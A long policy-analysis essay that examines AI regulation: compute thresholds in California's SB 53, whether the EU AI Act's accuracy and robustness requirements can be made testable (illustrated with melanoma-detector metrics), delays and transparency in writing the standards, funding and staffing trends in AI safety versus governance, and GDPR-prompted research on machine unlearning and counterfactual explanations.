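Under SB 53, a model below the threshold needs no transparency report when it goes on sale, and its developer is encouraged, but not required, to report incidents involving it. Anthropic would still need a safety plan under the California law if any of its models was above the threshold, but the plan would have to cover only those models. So the law may not apply to most of the models that Anthropic, a leading developer, released in the law's first year. The EU's lower threshold would cover any of them trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

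Lowering the American threshold also has a drawback. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks objected to a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted with a threshold of 10^25, because he thinks it would eventually cover many startups. This is likely as computation gets cheaper, unless the bill also exempts small companies by revenue. A revenue test does not go out of date when training methods improve, but it would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

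The same draft would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). This resembles the first-filter approach, because officials would use training computation to decide which models to examine and an estimate of harm to decide what to do about them. But estimating harm requires tests that predict what people will do with a model, and those tests are much less mature than the methods for calculating training computation.

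Developers are also considering other measures, including pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on loss limits and not pass each one until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss tracks ability more closely than computation does, because it reflects better methods as well as bigger machines. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't capture the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Those skills are among the most important for misuse, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker.

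California has a procedure for correcting its threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. Any change would still require the legislature to amend the law.

### Evidence due from 2027

So far the new duties have given researchers little information they didn't already have. The most useful findings of 2026 came from a company that released them voluntarily after its victim had gone public, and the official reports are either confidential or not yet due. That is a small gain for what was given up, but one year is a short trial, and the first summaries and Illinois's audits may add to it.

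Researchers can check this fairly soon. When California publishes its first summary, they can count the incidents in it that nobody outside the companies knew about. From 2028 they can see whether Illinois's auditors find departures from published safety plans that journalists and whistleblowers missed. If the audits regularly find such departures, unaudited plans were weaker evidence of safety than they appeared.

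It is harder to establish whether legal duties improve the safeguards themselves, because the largest developers sell the same models almost everywhere. One option is to compare kinds of misuse instead of places. The state laws cover help with biological weapons but not ordinary fraud, so independent testers could give each new generation of models the same sets of harmful requests and record how often the safeguards hold. Faster improvement on weapons than on fraud would be consistent with an effect of the law but would not prove it, since developers had other good reasons to work on weapons first. Equal progress on both would suggest that the law had added little.

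## European standards: whether "accuracy" and "robustness" can be made testable

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Without a test, two inspectors could examine the same system and disagree about whether it complies. Harmonised standards are supposed to provide that test, but people who study AI testing doubt that they can. A level of accuracy may be appropriate for one job and dangerous for another, and experiments can't determine how many errors people ought to tolerate. The standards are also very late, possibly because the science is missing or just because the committee is slow.

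### A detector that never finds cancer

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) applies the phrase to software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles. Anyone who tests such software has to choose which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on, and what score is good enough. The paper calls these choices "techno-normative" because each combines a technical method with a judgement about which errors matter most.

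Their opening example is an app that supposedly detects melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 people who use it have melanoma. A program that tells everyone they are healthy would be right about the other 998, so it would also be 99.8% accurate. The news headline behind the example claimed 99.8% accuracy "in ruling out cancer", which may mean the share of "healthy" results that are correct. The program would score 99.8% on that measure too, so we can't judge from this figure whether the app works well.

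The hypothetical results below are for 100,000 people, of whom 200 have melanoma. They compare the useless program with a strict detector, which flags few moles, and a sensitive detector, which flags many. Recall is the share of melanomas that a detector finds. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's success rates on people with melanoma and on people without it.

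| | Always "healthy" | Strict detector | Sensitive detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, out of 200 | 0 | 120 | 180 |
| False alarms, out of 99,800 healthy people | 0 | 998 | 4,990 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 98.9% | 95.0% |
| Recall | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Precision | No alarms | 10.7% | 3.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 79.5% | 92.5% |

The useless program scores highest on accuracy, and the detector that finds the most cancers scores lowest. Recall and balanced accuracy reverse that order. The strict detector, whose alarms send fewer healthy people to a dermatologist, scores best on precision. Ordinary accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, though hardly any patient would consider them so.

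The law does not require anyone to use that score. In its request for the standards, the Commission defined accuracy as a system's ability to do the job its designers intended, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy. The useless program fails by that definition. But an inspector choosing between the strict and the sensitive detector still needs a metric, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues find that neither the Act nor any existing technical standard specifies which one to use for which purpose. The Act requires companies to list and justify their metrics, but does not define what counts as a good justification.

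### Two averages with different winners

A developer who wants both high recall and high precision may combine them into one number. The simplest way is to average them, which gives the sensitive detector 46.7% and the strict one 35.4%. Machine-learning researchers more often use the F1 score, a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two figures. The strict detector's F1 score is 18.2%, and the sensitive one's is 6.7%. The two methods therefore rank the detectors differently, even though both give recall and precision equal weight.

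Developers can adjust the balance with a parameter β:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β of 1 gives the F1 score, and a higher β gives more weight to recall. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that the effect of β is not linear, although recall is usually described as counting β times as much as precision. They say this makes it hard to turn a moral judgement into a value of β, or to infer the judgement from β.

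The two detectors show how misleading β can be. The sensitive detector finds 60 more melanomas than the strict one and raises 3,992 more false alarms, or about 67 for each extra melanoma. Someone who thinks a missed melanoma is 100 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore prefer the sensitive detector. But when β is 5, the F score still ranks the strict detector first, by 51% to 46%, and the order changes only when β reaches about 5.9. An inspector who read that the developer had set β to 5 might conclude that the company valued finding cancer highly.

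A developer could instead multiply the number of missed melanomas by an explicit factor, such as 100, and add the number of false alarms. This is much easier to inspect, but it assumes that a death can be traded against a number of unnecessary appointments, which some ethicists reject. Reporting recall and precision separately avoids choosing a factor at first, but the developer then needs a minimum score for each, and setting one minimum higher than the other again requires a judgement about how missed melanomas compare with false alarms.

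Separate reporting is still better for anyone outside the company. The Act already requires technical documentation to report accuracy separately for the groups of people on whom a company intends to use the system, but it has no explicit rule against merging metrics. A standard could add one without deciding how many false alarms are acceptable for each melanoma detected.

### The data and the pass mark

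A score also depends on who is in the test. Suppose the company tests the sensitive detector on equal numbers of melanomas and harmless moles, as it might if it had few photographs of cancer. Precision would be 94.7%, because harmless moles would no longer outnumber melanomas. Among the 100,000 people above, only 3.5% of the same detector's alarms are correct. Both figures are accurate, but only the lower one describes how the detector would perform in a screening programme.

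An unbalanced test set can also hide a weakness, because melanoma looks different in different populations. If a test includes 190 melanomas on light skin and 10 on dark skin, a detector that finds 175 of the first group and 5 of the second has an overall recall of 90% but misses half the melanomas on dark skin. With only 10 cases on dark skin, the usual 95% interval for recall in that group runs from about 19% to 81%.

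The standard remedy is stratified sampling, in which researchers keep the proportions of each group the same in the training and test data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that combining several characteristics soon leaves too few cases in each group. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and five age bands make 50 combinations, so 200 melanomas would leave an average of four in each. Developers therefore often preserve the proportions of each characteristic separately, but not those of combinations such as older women with dark skin. They may also have several photographs of one patient. It is then better to keep all of that patient's photographs in the same set, because the aim is to predict results for new patients, but this makes it harder to balance the photographs by camera or type of mole.

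The last choice is the pass mark. If the software is compared with a doctor, the developer has to decide whether to use an average doctor or the best one, and whether the software must outperform the doctor on every metric. The pass mark also depends on the software's role. Software that replaced dermatologists who examine high-risk patients every year would have to do better than they do, while software that only supplemented visits to a family doctor could meet a lower standard. In some cases, software should arguably be held to a higher standard than people, because patients may find its decisions harder to challenge.

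Statistical uncertainty complicates any pass mark. Suppose the minimum recall is 88% and a detector finds 180 of 200 melanomas. Its measured recall is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 85% to 94%. The detector passes if only the measured recall has to reach 88%, but fails if the whole interval has to. With 2,000 melanomas and the same measured recall, the interval would narrow to roughly 89% to 91%, and the detector would pass under both rules.

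Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform metrics and thresholds cannot work across all the uses the Act covers. While the committee was still drafting the accuracy standard, they predicted that it would support "procedural compliance", with companies making the hard choices and authorities judging those choices afterwards. But their argument only rules out a single threshold for every use, so a committee could still set a minimum recall for melanoma software that replaces a dermatologist.

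Even a general standard could require a system to beat a program that always gives the most common answer. A cancer detector that never finds cancer would fail this test. The standard could also specify whether the whole confidence interval has to be above the pass mark, and how many cases a company needs before it may report a result for a group. These rules would stop a company from hiding its decision about which errors matter most, though they would not make that decision for it.

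### Robust in what respect, and against what

Robustness has a similar problem. An international technical report on neural networks, adopted by the European standards bodies, describes it as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no engineer can test. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) try a more modest definition, that small changes in a system's input should cause only small changes in its output. They find that it too leaves the important questions open. The program that always says "healthy" satisfies this definition perfectly, because its output never changes.

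They propose that a tester specify which aspect of performance must stay stable (robustness of what) and which disturbances the system must withstand (robustness to what).

The sensitive melanoma detector shows why the choice of performance measure matters. Suppose a clinic buys a new camera and the detector's recall falls from 90% to 45%, while its false alarms stay the same. The detector then misses 110 of the 200 melanomas instead of 20. But its accuracy falls only from 94.99% to 94.90%, because almost everyone screened has no melanoma. A company that defined robustness as stable accuracy could report that the new camera made almost no difference.

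For the disturbances, Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of medical software. Both used convolutional neural networks, a common design for recognising images, and both reported the AUROC, the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen ill person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The researchers tested robustness in completely different ways:

- **Kidney cancer.** The software examined slides of tissue. Researchers attacked it with images that they had altered slightly in order to fool it, using six methods at three strengths each. They measured the AUROC before and after, and how often the attacks succeeded.
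- **Tuberculosis.** The software examined chest X-rays. Researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, then tested it on other images from that hospital and on an American collection. They measured how much the AUROC changed with the new population.

Software could easily pass one of these tests and fail the other. A standard that required a robustness test without specifying which one would let the company choose the test it expected to pass. But the comparison does not show that each team picked the right test. A hospital using the kidney software will also see patients and scanners unlike those in the training data, so it might reasonably want both tests.

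According to Tamponi and colleagues, the disturbances that matter depend on the system's use, its data and the type of model. A self-driving car has to withstand deliberate attacks, but software that forecasts the spread of a virus may not need to. Photographs can be blurred or noisy, and text can contain typing errors. Some model designs are also easier to fool than others. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, can make a model more accurate but also more vulnerable to attack. Article 15 therefore requires two properties that can conflict, and it does not specify how much of one a developer may give up for the other.

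The drafters' instructions also conflict. The Commission's Joint Research Centre wanted a small number of requirements that apply to every kind of AI but are also "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues think this is hardly feasible. They prefer the Commission's formal request, which asks for at least a range of technical options and guidance on choosing among them. At the time, the published and planned work on robustness dealt almost entirely with neural networks, and they doubted it would be specific enough.

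### Two missed deadlines and one standard

In May 2023, a year before the EU adopted the Act, the Commission asked the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its counterpart for electrical technology (CENELEC) to draft the standards. They do this through a joint committee on AI. According to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the committee missed its April 2025 deadline, then missed the August deadline that the Commission set when it updated the request in June 2025.

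In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work, including an option to skip the formal vote that normally comes before publication. The following month the Commission proposed postponing the duties themselves, and the EU did so in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that cites the missing standards as one reason for the delay. The duties for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. Those for AI inside products covered by other EU safety laws begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The melanoma detector would probably fall under the later date because it is a medical device.

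Sources disagree about when the EU adopted this law. The Parliament's research service says that the Council and the Parliament adopted it on 29 May 2026, but the law's official title, as reproduced in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), gives the date as 8 July. The July date is the one to cite because it is part of the law's name. The later dates are not in doubt. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

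By October 2026 the committee had produced one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management: how a company organises and documents its work. The Parliament's research service dates its publication to October, but a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), already lists it as published. The two dates may refer to different steps, because standards bodies can issue a text before the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. A standard brings the presumption of conformity only once it has been cited.

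The first finished standard is therefore about process. Article 17 of the Act separately requires a quality management system, so the standard was needed and isn't a sign that the committee avoided the harder work. But a company could follow it fully and still sell the detector that misses half the melanomas on dark skin. The standard might require the company to record its tests, but the limits that the results must meet have to come from somewhere else.

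Sources differ on which draft will cover accuracy and robustness. An older data sheet from Portail Qualité assigns both to prEN 18229-2, the second part of a "trustworthiness framework", and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use the same number. In the July 2026 sheet, the first part covers logging, the second transparency and the third human oversight. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists accuracy as a fourth part, prEN 18229-4. The committee has evidently split the old drafts, and the German catalogue is only partly updated. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for the second part still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a summary that describes transparency. Accuracy now appears to have its own draft, but it is unclear which draft covers robustness.

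According to StandICT.eu's summary, the accuracy draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and "is not specific to any particular sector". This fits the forecast that the standard will describe how companies should choose a pass mark but will not set one.

If no standard is ready in time, companies will have to make their own case for compliance. The Act allows the European Commission to write "common specifications" itself. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. For general-purpose models, the Commission has not requested standards. It refers developers to its voluntary Code of Practice, which brings no presumption of conformity.

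### More time, or different rules

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus changed little of substance and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo mainly objects that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, so delaying the same demands does not solve the problem.

The criticism is fair for Article 15, because the postponement did not make "appropriate" any clearer. If the main obstacle is an unfinished draft, the extra 16 months could be enough for the committee to finish it. But if nobody can agree on what the draft should require, companies will face the same uncertainty in December 2027. Fewer or lighter duties would not remove that uncertainty either, unless the EU dropped the accuracy requirement.

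Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, offer a way to use the time. They agree that AI is unusually hard to standardise. A standard normally describes a test that gives the same result in two laboratories, but many AI systems give different outputs when run twice on the same input. Companies often do not control all their training data. They also update their models, so a test at launch may soon be out of date.

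They propose handling variable outputs by changing what counts as reproducible. Laboratories would need measurements that stay within stated limits, rather than identical outputs. A laboratory might run the melanoma detector 20 times, with small changes in lighting and software version, and report the average recall and how much it varied. If a second laboratory got an average of 89% where the first got 90%, and the standard allowed a difference of two points, the test would count as reproduced. This is a sensible solution to one technical obstacle, but it doesn't settle whether 90% recall is enough.

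Bisconti and Galisai propose general standards supplemented by a separate document for each sector, which they call a profile. The general standards would set out the process, the families of tests and the evidence a company must keep, and the profiles would add the thresholds. A clinical profile could set a minimum recall, a maximum rate of false alarms, and the range of disease rates for which both must hold. A rail profile could use the same basic tests with different limits. Tamponi and colleagues also want general standards with more specific ones beneath them, plus a public collection of current test methods that companies could contribute to.

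Both proposals fit the melanoma case well. The four choices become much easier once the use is fixed, and medicine already has specialists used to weighing missed diagnoses against false alarms. But medicine may be an unusually favourable example. Hiring software has few comparable groups of specialists, and the people affected disagree even about which measure of fairness to use. A profile would give that decision to a different committee, which might have no more right to make it.

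The division also requires more documents, and the committee has not finished the general ones. Bisconti and Galisai add that product regulators and digital regulators would each have to understand both layers, or each might assume the other was checking. A public collection of methods could also become outdated or self-serving if the companies that contribute tests have to pass them. Tamponi and colleagues would treat such contributions as informative only, which limits the danger but gives companies no legal protection for using them.

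### Who is choosing

If a standard does set limits, the people who write it will decide which errors Europeans have to accept. The public cannot easily find out who they are. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on the joint committee and for the minutes of one of its working groups. In July, still without an answer, the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It said that the process lacked transparency and that a few large companies dominated it. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold the documents.

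In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission defended the process by citing a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the independent experts could include consultants with industry clients, and the complaint had asked that consultants disclose their clients. A head count also doesn't measure who has time to write drafts and attend every meeting. The Commission also argued that companies will use the standards and have the necessary technical knowledge. That is a good reason to include companies, but it doesn't justify keeping their names secret.

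The Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more openness and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, the office publicised the outcome in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

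The suggestions do not bind CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, and the law on access to their working papers is unsettled. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires disclosure of harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), a letter from April, notes that the court took no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts, because they have no legal effect until it cites the finished standard.

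Openness in the committee would help most if the committee made the important choices. If it leaves them to companies, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect, the minutes will show only that it declined to make them. The public would then need to see how each company justified its metrics and pass marks, but those justifications are in technical files that companies prepare mainly for the authorities.

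### Missing science or slow procedure

The quality management standard offers a rough way to separate delay caused by procedure from delay caused by unsolved science. It needed no new method of measuring AI, and organisations have written standards of this kind for decades, yet it was 15 to 18 months late against the April 2025 deadline, depending on which publication date is right. The accuracy standard is now about 19 months late, so procedure alone could account for most of its delay so far.

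Several facts support this. The committee began work before the law's text was final in 2024, and the updated request of June 2025 gave it about two months. It could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard on AI management, because the European Commission found that the standard and the Act use "risk" in different senses. When a dozen or so officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, the main problems they found were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The last two are matters of organisation, while the level of detail may also reflect missing science. The option to skip a vote would also make little sense if the drafters were mainly waiting for research results.

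The comparison has limits. The committee may have finished the quality management standard first because it was the easiest, and may have moved people to it from harder drafts. The accuracy standard is still unfinished, so scientific problems could come to account for a larger share of the delay.

The missing science will probably affect the standard's content more than its timing. Article 15 tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which implies that they are not ready, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing them for this purpose. Researchers could supply better tests for new cameras and unfamiliar patients, but research cannot settle how many false alarms are acceptable to catch one melanoma. Someone has to decide that, and European standards committees usually avoid such decisions.

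This puts the committee in a difficult position, because the Commission will check that its requirements are clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, that its tests are reproducible, and that the requirements concern the product rather than the company's competence. A general accuracy standard would have difficulty meeting the first criterion if each company could choose the metric and pass mark, but fixing them for every use would make the standard wrong for many uses. Sector profiles are the most promising solution, at least where a sector has a body with the knowledge and authority to set limits.

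The committee's minutes would help establish the cause of the delay by showing whether meetings stalled over test methods, legal wording or competing interests. A fairly cheap trial could answer the separate question of whether the finished standard makes accuracy testable. Researchers could give several independent laboratories the standard, the same photographs and the three melanoma detectors, and ask each which detectors comply. If all the laboratories rejected the program that labels every image "healthy" but disagreed about the other two, the standard would exclude useless products without settling what level of accuracy is appropriate. If they agreed on all three, for reasons that dermatologists and patients accepted, that would show that the standard had made the phrase in Article 15 testable.

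## Whether people and money moved away from technical research

Critics of regulation worry that compliance work draws experts away from research. A broader worry is that AI safety as a whole has turned from solving technical problems to writing rules about them. Counts of staff, grants and papers can show whether technical research has shrunk since 2022, but not whether it would have grown faster if fewer people had taken an interest in rules.

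### Counting the people

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. The number doing non-technical work, which includes policy research, advocacy and forecasting, rose from 100 to 500. The technical share therefore fell from 75% to 55%, although the number of technical staff doubled.

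The number of technical researchers and their share of the field do not show whether any of them left for governance. Suppose a field has 80 technical researchers and 20 governance specialists, and three years later it has 160 and 140. The number of technical researchers has doubled, but their share has fallen from 80% to 53%. All 120 additional governance specialists might be lawyers and civil servants who would never have trained a model, in which case technical research lost nobody. Or 40 experienced researchers might have moved into governance while 120 newcomers took up technical work. The totals would be the same in both cases.

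The real fall in the technical share was probably between 5 and 20 points. McAleese's growth rates, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the others, imply about 340 technical and 230 non-technical staff in 2022, or 60% technical. These staff numbers are probably too high, because McAleese worked from founding dates and 2025 staff numbers, as though no organisation had grown since it opened.

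McAleese sorted people mainly by employer, not by what they do. He divided the British AI Security Institute into 50 technical and 25 governance staff, but put its American counterpart entirely under governance, although it tests models. A staff member at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley estimated that it had 18 technical staff, not the 10 he listed. A staff member at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people he listed there under governance worked on the relevant questions. Both corrections would raise the technical share in 2025.

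### Counting the grants and papers

Money is even harder to divide between technical and governance work. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events in the field's history, sorts grants by research direction. Governance grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $10.3 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023, when technical safety received $24.6 million. But the largest category, at $326 million, is field-building, which includes the £100 million the British government committed to the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, according to its *The Alignment Project*, so much of this money could reasonably count as technical.

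Different sources also give very different figures for the same funder. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts its 2024 technical spending at about $28 million based on a grants database, and about $50 million based on the funder's own description. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for the same year, but that figure includes security and field-building. On this broader measure, its commitments rose to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026. The 2026 total would exceed the $764 million in individual grants that the dataset records from all funders since 2005.

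Coefficient Giving did not publish a matching total for governance, so the technical share of its spending is unknown. Its largest AI safety grant, however, is for technical work: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes that this grant does not appear in Coefficient Giving's public database, so a count based on the database would omit it.

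Funding for governance is growing too. Manifund reports that the Astralis Foundation, which supports international cooperation and governance capacity as well as safety work, had mobilised more than $60 million in 2026 by August. Some funders do not separate governance from technical work. Jaan Tallinn, who funds much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants to support liability laws and labelling requirements as well as safety specifications and controls built into hardware.

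*A Genealogy of AI Safety* counted the preprints in an online archive that contain phrases specific to AI safety, and found that the number rose from 427 in 2022 to 3,813 in 2025. Some of that ninefold increase may come from researchers adopting the vocabulary for work they were already doing. There is no comparable count for governance, and much governance research appears outside the archive, in law journals and policy reports. McAleese found that the number of researchers who label themselves "AI governance" on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, but this also partly reflects a change in vocabulary.

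These sources are rough, but each shows that technical research grew. If governance work harmed technical research, it did so by slowing that growth or drawing away particular people.

### An institute that gave up on its own research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had worked on alignment since about 2003, is the best-known organisation to have moved from technical research to policy. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It had also become more hopeful about politics, because the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously after the release of ChatGPT than it had expected. Its new aim was an international agreement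 to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

The dates make it unlikely that policy work drew MIRI away from a thriving research programme. In December 2020 one of its leaders, Nate Soares, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI (2024) says it began scaling back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to governance and public awareness only in 2023. Its annual spending had already fallen from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. MIRI might have found another research plan if it had not turned to policy, but it had already spent two years looking for one.

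In a footnote to Bourgon's announcement, one MIRI colleague disagreed with the change, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that it should do more technical work in support of regulation, such as safety standards. A reader warned that MIRI would probably have little political influence but would "succeed at dissuading people from doing technical research". A count of staff who left would not include any students who chose another field for this reason.

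MIRI's governance team also does some technical work. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists about 400 research questions, some technical and some institutional, including how governments could use controls on specialised chips to enforce a long halt to dangerous AI development. McAleese's survey records MIRI as a technical organisation that closed in 2024 and an advocacy organisation that opened the same year, so it leaves out technical work of this kind.

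### Governments that pay for research

A job change can look like a move away from technical research when it isn't. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the British AI institute, where he started in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls thinking he was giving up technical safety research to advise policymakers, because he believed that most of the research he wanted to do required an AI company's models. He now calls this "a bad take", because there was much more scope for independent research than he had thought, and safety teams inside companies tended to pursue a narrow range of strategies.

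In 2026 Irving and colleagues from the institute's alignment team joined researchers from the nonprofit Timaeus to found Resolution. Their announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, sets a target of 40 to 80 staff within two years. Anyone who counted Irving as a loss to technical research in 2024 would have had to change that judgement by 2026.

The British institute has also funded alignment research elsewhere. The government announced the institute's Alignment Project in summer 2025, as reported in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with grants for 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). The government promised a second round for summer 2026, but according to the project's website, applications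 are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

Some of the £27 million is private money, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft, Anthropic and several charities also support the fund. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, warn that public funding of alignment may replace work that companies would have done anyway, because better-aligned systems are also more useful products. They advise governments to favour research that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it improves products. OpenAI's contribution raises a similar problem, because the company may have taken it from its own alignment budget.

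Other moves had little to do with regulation. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years, then disbanded it in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, complained publicly that safety had come second to products. Some organisations have expanded both technical research and governance work. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes a research nonprofit's plan to grow from 15 technical researchers to more than 30 while opening a technical governance division.

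### Deleting one person from a model

Laws can also prompt technical research by requiring something that nobody knows how to do efficiently. The GDPR, in force since 2018, gives people a right to erasure, which lets them make an organisation delete their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent it relied on. The provision does not mention models already trained on the data. Such a model has no single entry to change, as with Schrems's birthday, so the only sure remedy is to retrain it without the data.

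Computer scientists use the term machine unlearning for methods that remove data's influence from a model with less computation than retraining. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term in 2015, a year before the EU adopted the GDPR. They also had security in mind, since engineers may need to remove data that an attacker has planted. The GDPR therefore did not start the field, but many later papers cite its right to erasure as a reason for the work.

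One of these papers, by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues in 2019, proposed splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each part and letting the models vote. To delete a record, the company retrains only the model that used it. With 20 equal parts, one deletion costs about a twentieth of full retraining. The saving shrinks when requests arrive together. If 50 people ask at once and their records are spread at random, the expected share of models that need retraining is

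1 − (19/20)^50 ≈ 92%.

Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which usually makes it less accurate. This is a serious drawback for large language models, which need enormous amounts of text.

Researchers have mostly tried to remove unwanted information from language models by adjusting the finished weights until the model stops producing it. This often only hides the information. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after routine compression, which stores each weight less precisely.

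So unlearning has not solved the legal problem for these models. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If a company used the data unlawfully, a regulator may order it to delete the model. But the board did not set a test for when unlearning counts as erasure, so researchers still don't know what standard their methods have to meet.

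In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues published a test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, together with a method for making models unlearn such knowledge. This made unlearning, which many researchers had developed for privacy, a possible safeguard against misuse as well, although the same doubts remain about whether the knowledge is really gone. Counts of safety funding largely miss this work. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* tracks papers on unlearning but records no individual grants for it, presumably because the money came through universities, companies and general science budgets.

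### Explaining a refusal

The GDPR also influenced research on explanations, partly because its requirements were unclear. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. A recital, an introductory passage without binding force, also mentions an explanation of the individual decision. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the law would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it did not, because the binding articles required much less.

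Later in 2017, Wachter and Mittelstadt worked with the computer scientist Chris Russell on a kind of explanation that companies could give whatever the law turned out to mean. A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have had to be different for the decision to change. To find one, a program looks for a new set of details x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the person's actual details, f(x′) is the score the model would give the new details x′, and y′ is the score needed for the desired result. The function d measures how far the new details are from the actual ones, and a large λ forces the score close to y′.

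Suppose a lender calculates a score by doubling an applicant's income in thousands of euros and subtracting five points for each missed payment, and requires 50 points for a loan. Someone who earns €28,000 and has missed two payments gets 56 − 10 = 46 and is refused. The lender could tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of €30,000 or with only one missed payment. It could do the same with a model too complicated for anyone to understand, because finding these changes requires only the model's inputs and outputs.

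In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice came close to endorsing this approach. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough.

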